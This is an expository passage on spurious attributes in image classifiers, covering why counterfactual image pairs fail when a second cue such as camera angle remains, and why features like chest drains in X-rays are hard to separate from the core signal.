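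A second spurious attribute can undo the benefit of fixing the first. In the earlier example of waterbirds photographed from boats, the camera angle also predicts the label. Pasting a gull onto grass changes the background but keeps the angle. A network that relies entirely on the angle would treat both images in every pair alike and fit all the training labels. The pairs would rule out reliance on the background but not on the angle, so the developer would need new pairs for that. Even a known attribute requires varied examples. Kumar and colleagues note that counterfactual examples remove an unwanted concept only as well as they cover it. Pairs that replace lakes with forests, for example, may not help with beaches.

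Some attributes are hard to separate from the core feature. Petryk and colleagues say their method works only when the attribute and the core feature occupy different pixels, so it couldn't stop an age-estimation network from using race. Chest drains pose a similar problem, because a box around the lungs may include the drain. An editor could erase the drain but not the treatment's effect on the lung, so the edited X-ray could still differ from that of an untreated patient. A radiologist might notice the difference, but correcting it would probably take real X-rays of untreated patients.
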